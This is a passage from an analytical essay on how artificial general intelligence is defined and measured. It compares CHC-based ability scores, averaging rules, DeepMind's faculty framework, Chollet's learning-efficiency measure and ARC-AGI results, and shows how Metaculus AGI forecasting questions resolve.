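| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
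| Auditory processing | Write down speech recorded in a noisy pub | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storage because they stop learning when their training ends, and each new session starts from the same point. The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for these two models, both now old. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it work as an agent.

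The researchers divide the 10 points for each ability among narrower abilities. Four of the points for reasoning, for example, come from Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out what is missing from a pattern. The AI can earn 2 points for puzzles described in words and 2 for puzzles shown in pictures. For each format, it gets no points below the human median, 1 point between the median and the 90th percentile, and 2 points from the 90th percentile up.

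Splitting the points this way helps separate reasoning from visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when they were presented in words rather than pictures, and beat most people on the worded version. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) They conclude that the models' remaining trouble with these puzzles probably lies in perception.

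A fixed list also makes cheating harder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten areas come from an existing theory, so a developer can't pass by choosing the ones its system is good at. But it adds that covering ten areas is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, and the definition requires only the first.

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and they may vary differently among machines. GPT-5, for example, is good at mathematics but can't form new memories, a combination that would be a medical disorder in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a calculation by Krakauer from models' scores on four benchmarks. Among models from 2023 and 2024, a single underlying factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores. After the arrival of models that reason at length before answering,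 it accounted for 64 per cent. Four benchmarks are very few, but the change suggests that a single score now captures less of how models differ than it used to.

*A Definition of AGI* partly allows for this. Reasoning puzzles predict people's other abilities well, but the paper says this may not be true for AI, and it weights every ability equally to show "agnosticism" about which matter most. Equal weights still depend on how someone divides up the list of abilities.

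### Recalculating GPT-5's score

An employer who wants an AI for written office work might give 20 per cent of the weight to each of the first four abilities in the table and divide the last 20 per cent equally among the other six. GPT-5's score would then rise from 57 to 79. Someone who wants a household companion might instead give 20 per cent each to working memory, long-term storage, vision and speed, and divide the rest equally among the other six. GPT-5 would then score 37.

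The list treats memory as three abilities. If we average them into one and weight the eight abilities equally, GPT-5 scores 65. Vision counts for more than its official 10 points, because 4 points for working memory and 2 for reasoning also depend on pictures. A system that can't see therefore loses at least 16 points. GPT-5 still beats GPT-4 under any positive weights, because it did at least as well on all ten abilities.

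An average also lets strengths make up for a complete lack of something else. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing for long-term storage would score 90. *A Definition of AGI* says that such a system would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and recommends publishing the ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wanted the total itself to reflect the weak parts. He replaced the average with a family of rules called generalised means:

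M<sub>p</sub> = ( (s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n )<sup>1/p</sup>,

where s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities has an average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. One that scores 50 on both gets 50 every time.

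Fourati averaged the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 so that he didn't have to pick a single one. GPT-5's score fell to 24 per cent and GPT-4's to 7 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on how he handled zeros. GPT-5's zero for storage should make its geometric mean zero, however good it is at everything else. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of full marks. The table below applies different rules to the profile above. (Fourati's own figures for the first three rows are a point higher because he started from a total of 58.)

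| Rule | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Average | 57 |
| Generalised mean with *p* = ½ | 49 |
| Geometric mean, counting the zero as a millionth of full marks | 15 |
| Geometric mean, counting the zero as 1 per cent | 39 |
| Geometric mean, leaving the zero alone | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 |

Counting the zero as 1 per cent would also raise Fourati's combined score from 24 to about 36. No experiment could determine which tiny number to use in place of zero, since a model that remembers a millionth of what a person does is indistinguishable from one that remembers nothing. The rule also exaggerates early progress. If GPT-5's memory score rose from a millionth of full marks to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise by 24 points, but a further rise to 30 per cent would add only 15.

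The choice of averaging rule can also change which model is ahead, even when no score is zero. Fourati lists the scores of several models on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of them and had the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5. But Claude had the higher geometric mean, about 42 to 40. Most of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2.

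Fourati argues that his measure is more realistic because human abilities depend on one another, and a severe weakness in one usually goes with wider impairment, but this is evidence only about people. He also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 per cent on his measure than to its average. But percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to one another, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the average instead.

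A better reason to penalize weak abilities is that some work needs every ability at once. A pilot who can't see the runway can't make up for it with excellent arithmetic. An average makes more sense when the system will do separate jobs and someone else can do the ones it is bad at.

### Notes, search engines and "capability contortions"

*A Definition of AGI* bans external tools in its tests of textual working memory, long-term storage and the tendency to make up facts. Examiners also test long-term storage in a new session, so that the model can't look back at what it read earlier. These rules are meant to expose workarounds that the paper calls "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, and one that misremembers facts may search the internet.

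The paper's objection is partly practical. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can find published facts, but it can't replace a growing record of the system's own past. The ban on tools lowers GPT-5's total by at most 14 points, since full marks for storage and for avoiding invented facts would raise it from 57 to 71.

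The paper's boundary between contortions and genuine abilities is hard to justify. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that sometimes writes out its reasoning before answering. The critic who imagined an AI built like Vinge's tines asked why this is not also a contortion, since it uses skill with words to make up for weak logic. The paper also suggests that an extra module that keeps adjusting the model's weights might be acceptable as long-term memory. A file of notes would not count, even if the system could use it to recall the same things a week later.

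Suppose the methane engineer remembers the distant past as we do, but uses radio to store each week's events in a crystal under its refinery. If examiners jammed the radio, they would give it zero for long-term storage. The engineer might object that they had caused its forgetfulness by removing part of its memory.

A defender of testing without tools could answer that we take people's phones away in exams, and that someone with amnesia who keeps an excellent diary still has amnesia. This is a good reason to use such a test as a diagnosis, because it shows what the diary is making up for, but a weaker reason to make the result part of a definition. If notes fail after a few weeks, a test that lasts that long will show it without a ban. The case for banning search engines is stronger, because a system that looks up an answer may be relying on what somebody else knows, while its notes contain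 what it has learned itself.

The software around a model can greatly affect its score. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, when it used the organisers' software, and 99.9 per cent when it used OpenAI's own, which improved the model's memory.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind took the opposite view of tools in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) test the whole system, including any tools and modules built into it. They argue that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may not be separable, and that results for the model alone would be a poor guide to the performance of the systems people will actually use. They add that the human brain has modules too.

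They acknowledge two difficulties. The same model will seem more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They let each test's designer decide how to handle such cases, but require that people in the comparison group have the same tools.

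Their list also has ten entries. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed off the list because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thought, and would measure it separately. Speed makes up a tenth of the other score.

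Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book of Goertzel's, co-wrote the paper. His 2007 formula with Hutter did not mention people. The new paper calls it possible, "even likely", that "some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant" to artificial systems, and expects machines to have abilities that people lack, so it does not treat people as the standard for every mind. The two projects are compatible, since the formula is meant to define intelligence in any agent, and the framework is meant to show how a particular machine compares with people.

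The examiners report a score for each faculty but no total. They give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and each score is the percentage of those adults that the system beats. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition, and nobody has to weigh one against the other. Weights are still needed within each faculty, for example to combine the memory tests into one memory score. Requiring a system to beat the median on all ten faculties would judge it by its lowest score, as Fourati's rule does at its strictest.

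So far the framework is mostly a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the biggest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The older score's tests are rougher, but anyone can already use them.

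### Which human to compare with

Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so, since (1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024. They are related, so the true proportion is higher. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would succeed. Under the same assumptions, about one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, which is the highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe. For half of the sample to pass on all ten, the examiners would have to set the pass mark at about the 14th percentile.

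Age makes a consistently good profile even less likely. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) summarise research in which processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, while accumulated knowledge peaks much later. A person is therefore not at their best on both at the same time.

The "well-educated adult" who scores 100 in *A Definition of AGI* is an unusual person. Most of the fluency tests require only what a typical educated adult can do, but full marks on the pattern puzzles require scoring in the top tenth of the population. Three points are for making images and short videos, which nobody can do without tools; one example is a video of a bear catching a fish. The paper says that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree is not enough to reach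 it.

Other definitions compare machines with experts. This makes sense if the question is whether a machine could replace a professional, since a patient doesn't care whether a surgeon is better than the median adult. Matching the best expert in every field is much more demanding. One mind would have to play chess like Magnus Carlsen, do physics like a great physicist and play the piano like a concert pianist. No person comes close, and if Gopnik is right that some abilities trade off against each other, perhaps no person could. *A Definition of AGI* rejects such a "superhuman aggregate" as its standard.

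A standard for *general* intelligence should be one that ordinary people meet, since our idea of general intelligence comes from them. That favours either a threshold well below the human median on each ability or a rule that lets a system be weak at a few things, as most people are. A system that outdoes the best humans at everything could be called superhuman AI instead.

### The methane engineer's results

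The engineer would do far better on these tests than in the kitchen, because *A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement and touch in order to test the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". The engineer could earn most of the points for mathematics and reasoning soon after learning English.

But the definition treats hearing differently. An engineer that can't hear sound in air would lose 7 of the 10 points for auditory processing and another 2 for auditory working memory. The other 3 points for auditory processing depend on a voice that sounds natural and keeps up with human conversation. A deaf professor would lose the same 9 points for hearing, and so could score at most 91. A definition that puts a deaf professor below the human level has the same fault as a coffee test that Hawking would have failed.

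The engineer would also lose points for not knowing our culture. One question is about who took credit for levitating Nessarose in the film *Wicked*, and another uses a map from the video game *Super Metroid*. By the paper's own account, its examples are in English and not culturally neutral. The engineer could study for these questions, as it could for the coffee test, though knowledge of *Wicked* may seem irrelevant to refineries.

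DeepMind's framework would let the engineer keep its crystal and would not count slow replies against its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They treat reading text directly as a separate form of perception, because language models receive text without seeing it, and ask only that an AGI understand text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. The engineer would need this kind of allowance because it would receive text by radio. Burnell and colleagues do not explain how a missing sense would affect the percentile for perception, though, and the engineer would probably still be near the bottom for social cognition, because the comparison group grew up among humans.

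Neither design gives credit for abilities that people don't have. The DeepMind paper notes that some machines perceive their surroundings with lasers and says later versions should include such abilities. Until then, a mind that is weak in one human ability but has five strengths people lack will look worse than a mind without that weakness or those strengths. The paper claims only that a system weak in one of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of *human* intelligence. That is true of the engineer, though no human can match the engineer at finding a leaking valve by its radio noise.

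## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Learning is one of the ten faculties in DeepMind's framework. François Chollet had earlier proposed measuring intelligence by learning alone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". By this standard, if two people start with the same relevant knowledge and end up playing a new game equally well, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent.

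### How developers can buy skill

Chollet objects to testing finished skill because developers can produce as much of it as they like without making the system any better at coping with something new. They can do this by building in knowledge. An engineer who solves a problem from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Developers can also add data. A look-up table with good responses to millions of situations from one video game could play that game superbly by always using the closest match, yet be useless at any other.

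Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it had learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

### Dividing by knowledge and experience

Chollet's measure therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. In simplified form, it is

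Intelligence = average over tasks of [ *w* × *θ* × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ].

In the definitions below, the "solution" to a task is the shortest program that performs it to the required standard.

- *w* is the weight of the task.
- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as having learned it.
- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplied.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information the system received while learning, measured against the length of the solution. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same lesson several times.
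- *G*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing if we combine the system's starting state with the simplest program that would have handled all the practice examples. It is high when the test differs a lot from the practice.

Suppose three systems learn a new board game and all reach a skill of 0.9. The game has a weight of 1.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
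|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, *P* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty, *G* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.09 |

The quick learner's score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.45. The slow learner plays just as well but scores half as much, because its priors and experience add up to twice as much. The pre-programmed system needed hardly any practice, so its total is the same as the quick learner's. It scores lowest because it started with nine-tenths of the solution, which left at most a tenth to work out.

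Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. He offers it as a guide for designing tests and says it is not the "one true" definition. He also considered counting time, energy, computation and risk, but left them out.

### What the measure offers an alien

Wozniak estimates that a person spends ten or twenty years learning what it takes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. A test of finished skill ignores those years when it compares the person with the methane engineer. Chollet's formula divides by whatever the person learned in those years. If the engineer can steer a machine to make a decent cup of coffee after a few months of practice, the engineer might well score higher than the person.

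The formula can even favour a mind that starts with less of the solution. Suppose a person starts with half of it and an alien starts with a tenth, and each learns the rest. *P* + *E* is 1 for both, but *G* can be as high as 0.9 for the alien and only 0.5 for the person, so the alien could score higher for the same skill.

This advantage disappears in practice because nobody can fully measure what a mind starts with. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that have similar starting knowledge, can learn the same tasks, and can reach the same level of skill. Two very different minds may have few such tasks in common. If the engineer can never learn to judge a flavour and we can never learn to hear a valve's radio noise, the comparison excludes both tasks and, with them, much of what makes each mind distinctive.

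Chollet also ties the measure to human tasks. If the aim is to measure human-like intelligence, he gives tasks irrelevant to human experience a weight of zero, and he calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary". He argues that any measure needs a range of tasks, that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that human-relevant tasks are the only range we can "meaningfully approach and assess" at present. It is hard to dispute that a measure needs some range, since rankings depend on how tasks are weighted. But his claim that the range must be human depends on what examiners can currently do, and people who test elephants and dolphins already assess some abilities that matter more to those animals than to us. Chollet accepts that a very different intelligence could exist and have value.

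### Objects, numbers, shapes and agents

To compare people and machines on equal terms, Chollet wanted tests that require only what people know from birth. He took his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
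- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The methane engineer would probably share most of this knowledge. It handles valves, proves theorems and works with colleagues, so it must know something about objects, numbers and agents. Chollet notes that evolution can encode in genes only what stays true of the environment for a very long time, and that other primates share much of this knowledge. Creatures that evolved among solid objects on another planet might have similar innate knowledge.

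A mind that lives in the clouds of a gas giant might have no concept of a separate object that stays whole when it moves, because nothing around it keeps an edge for long and clouds merge when they meet. It might still predict storms far better than we can. If we showed it three pictures in which a red block slides until it touches a blue one, it would first have to work out what a block is, while a person would see the rule at once. It could baffle us just as much with a test made of three pictures of swirling gas.

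Chollet acknowledges that a system without human starting knowledge would be at a "critical disadvantage" in learning human tasks, and writes that examiners should bear this in mind when they read its score. A low score would therefore be weak evidence about the cloud-dweller's intelligence. The list still excludes far fewer minds than a test set in a kitchen does, and it has the advantage of being written down. Chollet adds that psychologists are not certain the list is correct even for people.

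### The ARC puzzles

Chollet turned these ideas into a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets one more starting grid and has to draw the grid that the rule produces, with the right size and every cell correct. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the solver finds the shape that appears most often. The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things, and Chollet kept some of them secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

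He first tried the puzzles on three people with high IQs, who worked separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, published in 2025, the organisers tested more than 400 people without training. A puzzle took them about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle in the original set.

The puzzles did not stop developers from raising a model's skill through large amounts of training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that leading models have had something like this training, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6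 as magenta. The ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC.

In 2025 the winning entry in the foundation's competition solved 24 per cent of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25 per cent. Chollet had thought that a solver would need to build programs from a hand-coded library of human-like concepts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, using a freely available language model that writes and tests programs to solve the puzzles. Chollet was right about the programs, but the model seems to have learned most of the concepts from its training.

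### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give every solver the same few examples and are scored by the percentage of puzzles solved, so the score does not show how much experience a solver needed. Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would be closer to his definition. The foundation released one, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Each game adds new ideas over several levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The game waits for each move, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage.

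The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, it means that some people can solve each one. Many of the testers failed. Designers also reworked games that people found too hard. This process would have excluded any game that suits the cloud-dweller but baffles people.

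The score for a level compares the number of actions the machine took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a machine takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, since a player can sometimes get through the first one by luck. The baseline is the middle performer among people who completed the level or, if two share the middle, the one who used more actions. It leaves out everyone who got stuck, so on a level that defeated many people, a machine that matches it has done better than a typical tester.

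### Scores at the end of 2026

When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The scores below are from December. They come from Faisal and, for September's GPT-6 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
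| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard software lets a model pass notes to itself from one move to the next, but does not preserve the reasoning behind its earlier moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that an earlier model could solve all six levels of one game when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history as it grew long. Under the official conditions, no leading model had got past the first level of that game.

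The last column of the table is the fairer comparison with people, who can usually remember why they made their last move. But the foundation had good reason to be wary of special software. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero without help and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored zero either way. Unlike software that only preserves the model's own reasoning, software of this kind can contain its designers' knowledge of the games.

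The foundation had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 when it learned unseen games in as few actions as people. AI has now met that standard. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out each game's rules and recorded them in its own shorthand. Frieder's much smaller system, which ran offline on a single graphics card, scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. It learned each game by testing guesses and keeping files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. *A Definition of AGI* would not count such files as memory, though they are a large part of how the system learns.

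### What the number of actions leaves out

Chollet's denominator is *P* + *E*, and a count of actions measures only part of it, because it leaves out what the system knew beforehand. Astra's training may have included many puzzle games, and the testers had presumably played some too. The foundation sensibly tries to make this knowledge irrelevant by inventing new games, but nobody has measured how well that works.

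The score also doesn't count thinking, so a system can consider thousands of plans before each move and still get full marks. Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than people did, but its run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 a game, including the bonus for solving it.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the competition, treats "action efficiency" and "learning efficiency" as the same thing. But a player who suspects a trap may use extra moves to check for it, which is a reasonable way to learn in a game with no penalty for extra moves. The foundation's published prompt tells the model that its goal is to win and does not mention that its moves are counted. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that the comparison is useful evidence about behaviour but warns against defining good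 reasoning as human-like efficiency. Two players can finish in the same number of moves after forming quite different ideas of the game.

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A perfect score on small grid games is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, which critics had long doubted, but weaker evidence that it can learn to pour coffee or manage an office. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but said it did not prove AGI, and he expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

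### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a list of skills, but reject his use of humans as the standard. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn tasks "outside the human domain that have utility". They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They argue that tests tied to human performance limit researchers to human tasks and human constraints.

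A machine that quickly learned to find leaks by radio noise would score under the second half of this definition, but not on the human-based tests, because no person could do the same. The first half still depends on people, since it requires the system to outdo them at everything they can do, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. The methane engineer could learn to run a new refinery in a week and still fail because it would never give better massages than a human.

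The definition also leaves open what "fast" means. A program that gets through a thousand years of simulated play in a weekend has learned quickly in elapsed time, but slowly by Chollet's measure, which counts experience. Goldfeder and colleagues name this kind of self-play as a way to surpass people, so they seem willing to measure speed by elapsed time. That measure suits a factory that can simulate its work, but a doctor facing a disease with twelve known cases needs a system that can learn from twelve cases, however long it takes.

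Then someone has to decide which tasks have utility. Goldfeder and colleagues need this condition to exclude endless pointless tasks, but they leave utility undefined. They suggest economic value or agreement within society as possible standards, and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But the choice greatly affects the result. If one system learns tax law faster and another learns protein design faster, their ranking again depends on the weights given to those tasks.

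Judging tasks by economic value would favour whatever people with money want, so learning to sell them cosmetics could count for more than learning to treat a disease of the poor. Judging tasks by agreement within society would give different results in different societies. Neither standard works well for a regulator, who may care most about how fast a system could learn to do something almost everyone wants to prevent. People may also not recognise the value of an ability they lack until a machine has it. Goldfeder and colleagues would do better to require anyone who uses their definition to publish a list of tasks and say who chose them.

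### Whether slow learners are less intelligent

Imagine two mathematicians who prove equally deep theorems, though one learned the subject in five years and the other in fifteen. The first is the better learner, but it seems odd to call the second a less intelligent mathematician now. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, makes the related point that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence probably includes more.

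The formula gives a stranger result for a species whose children inherit their parents' knowledge and are born able to do all the mathematics their parents could. For those tasks *P* is 1 and *G* is 0, so the children score zero even though they can explain every step of a proof. They would earn credit only for mathematics that was new to them.

Chollet would reply that skill is the product of intelligence and should not be confused with it. This is persuasive for a chess program or a table of stored moves, but less so for a skill that involves constant thought. In his scheme, the finished product may keep a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task, yet he calls it "non-intelligent". A mathematician whose brain injury prevents her from forming lasting memories could no longer learn a new field, but if she can still find an original proof in an afternoon, she is plainly using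 her intelligence.

How fast a system learns and how well it performs are both worth knowing, and neither can be inferred from the other. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the specified task done. A patient who needs a routine operation has no reason to care how long the surgeon took to learn it, but the hospital's managers might care if they expect to replace the equipment next year, because the surgeon would then have to learn to use the new equipment.

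## How the definition changes AGI forecasts

A forecast of AGI predicts when some system will meet a definition, so rewording the definition can change the predicted date even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology. In one survey of AI researchers, a question about human tasks and a question about human jobs produced dates 69 years apart. Forecasters also need a way to tell when a system has met the definition.

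### How a forecasting question resolves

Every question on the forecasting website Metaculus has written criteria. Each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines these answers into one forecast. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, according to that forecast. When somebody reports that a system has met the criteria, administrators check the report and "resolve" the question, meaning they settle the answer so the site can score the forecasters.

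Sometimes a forecasting question's criteria don't fit what actually happens. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked about a prize for passing a Turing test. It closed in March 2025, and its official answer is "Ambiguous". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

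### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI. Each has four conditions, and a single system must meet all four. Barnett (2020) opened the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. A Manifold prediction market with the same title copies its criteria.

| Question | Condition | Thinking it tests | Human body, manner or schooling it needs |
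|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of Loebner silver-medal standard | Conversation | Passing for a person |
| Weakly general | The Winograd Schema Challenge | Working out what a pronoun refers to | A human language and everyday human knowledge |
| Weakly general | The SAT, an American university entrance exam | School-level reasoning | Familiarity with American schoolwork |
| Weakly general | The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Exploring and planning | Following a screen and timing jumps |
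| General | A two-hour Turing test with text, pictures and sound | Conversation under difficult questioning | Passing for a person |
| General | Exams in many subjects, with at least 75% in each and 90% on average | Knowledge and reasoning | Human schooling |
| General | Programming problems of job-interview standard, with 90% right at the first attempt | Programming | Little beyond reading the question |
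| General | Building a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions | Following a plan, reasoning about space | Handling small parts made for human fingers |

The methane engineer would do well at the programming problems once it had learned to read them. It would probably fail the two-hour Turing test, in which the judges must ask questions "designed to advantage human participants". This bias against other minds is deliberate, because the judges' job is to identify the participant that is not human. The model car test is fairer than the coffee test because a system may use any "appropriate actuators" and does not have to find its way around a stranger's house.

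The harder question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, a system's developers can credibly state that it would meet them, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts of his choosing can decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day somebody first described the system in public, which could be well before the decision.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, judged in February 2026 that models had met three of the four "weakly general" conditions, leaving only the Atari game. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, though a single newer model could presumably pass all three. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent.

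The forecast date for this easier question has repeatedly moved later. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. By October 2025 it had moved to August 2027, and by July 2026 to 3 September 2027. Over the same nine months, the median for the harder question moved nearly three years earlier, from October 2033 to November 2030. By early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. One plausible explanation is that the easier question depends on one old video game, so general progress in AI does little to bring its date forward, especially if no laboratory has a commercial reason to run the demonstration.

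Meeting every condition would not prove that a system was generally intelligent. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to give itself truly new abilities, could pass. The question would then resolve on a false positive.

### Why the slowest condition sets the date

Suppose a developer's systems will pass the exams in year 1, the programming test in year 2, the long Turing test in year 4 and the model car test in year 8. AGI arrives in year 1 if it means passing any one of these, in year 4 if it means passing three, and in year 8 if it means passing all four. Faster progress in programming would not change the year 8 date.

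Now suppose that in year 2 these systems can finish programming jobs that take an expert one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. By year 8 it has doubled 12 times, to 4,096 hours, or about two years of work for one person. The first system to qualify as AGI, having just learned to assemble a toy Ferrari, would then also be able to do two years of a programmer's work in a single job. AI systems would have been exceptional programmers for years before any of them met the definition.

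Uncertainty pushes the date back further, even if no condition is obviously the slowest. If each of the four conditions has an independent 50 per cent chance of being met by year 8, the chance that all four are met by then is (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or one in 16. For an even chance of meeting all four, each must have a chance of about 84 per cent, since 0.84<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.5. If each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, the conditions reach that level in year 11. The real delay would be shorter, because the same advance often helps with several conditions.

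A forecaster therefore has to guess which condition will be met last. For Barnett's question, it may well be assembling the model car, since robots still often fail at household chores. If so, his question is mostly about robotics, and its median forecast is a poor guide to when machines will outperform people at non-physical work.

### Tasks by 2047, jobs by 2116

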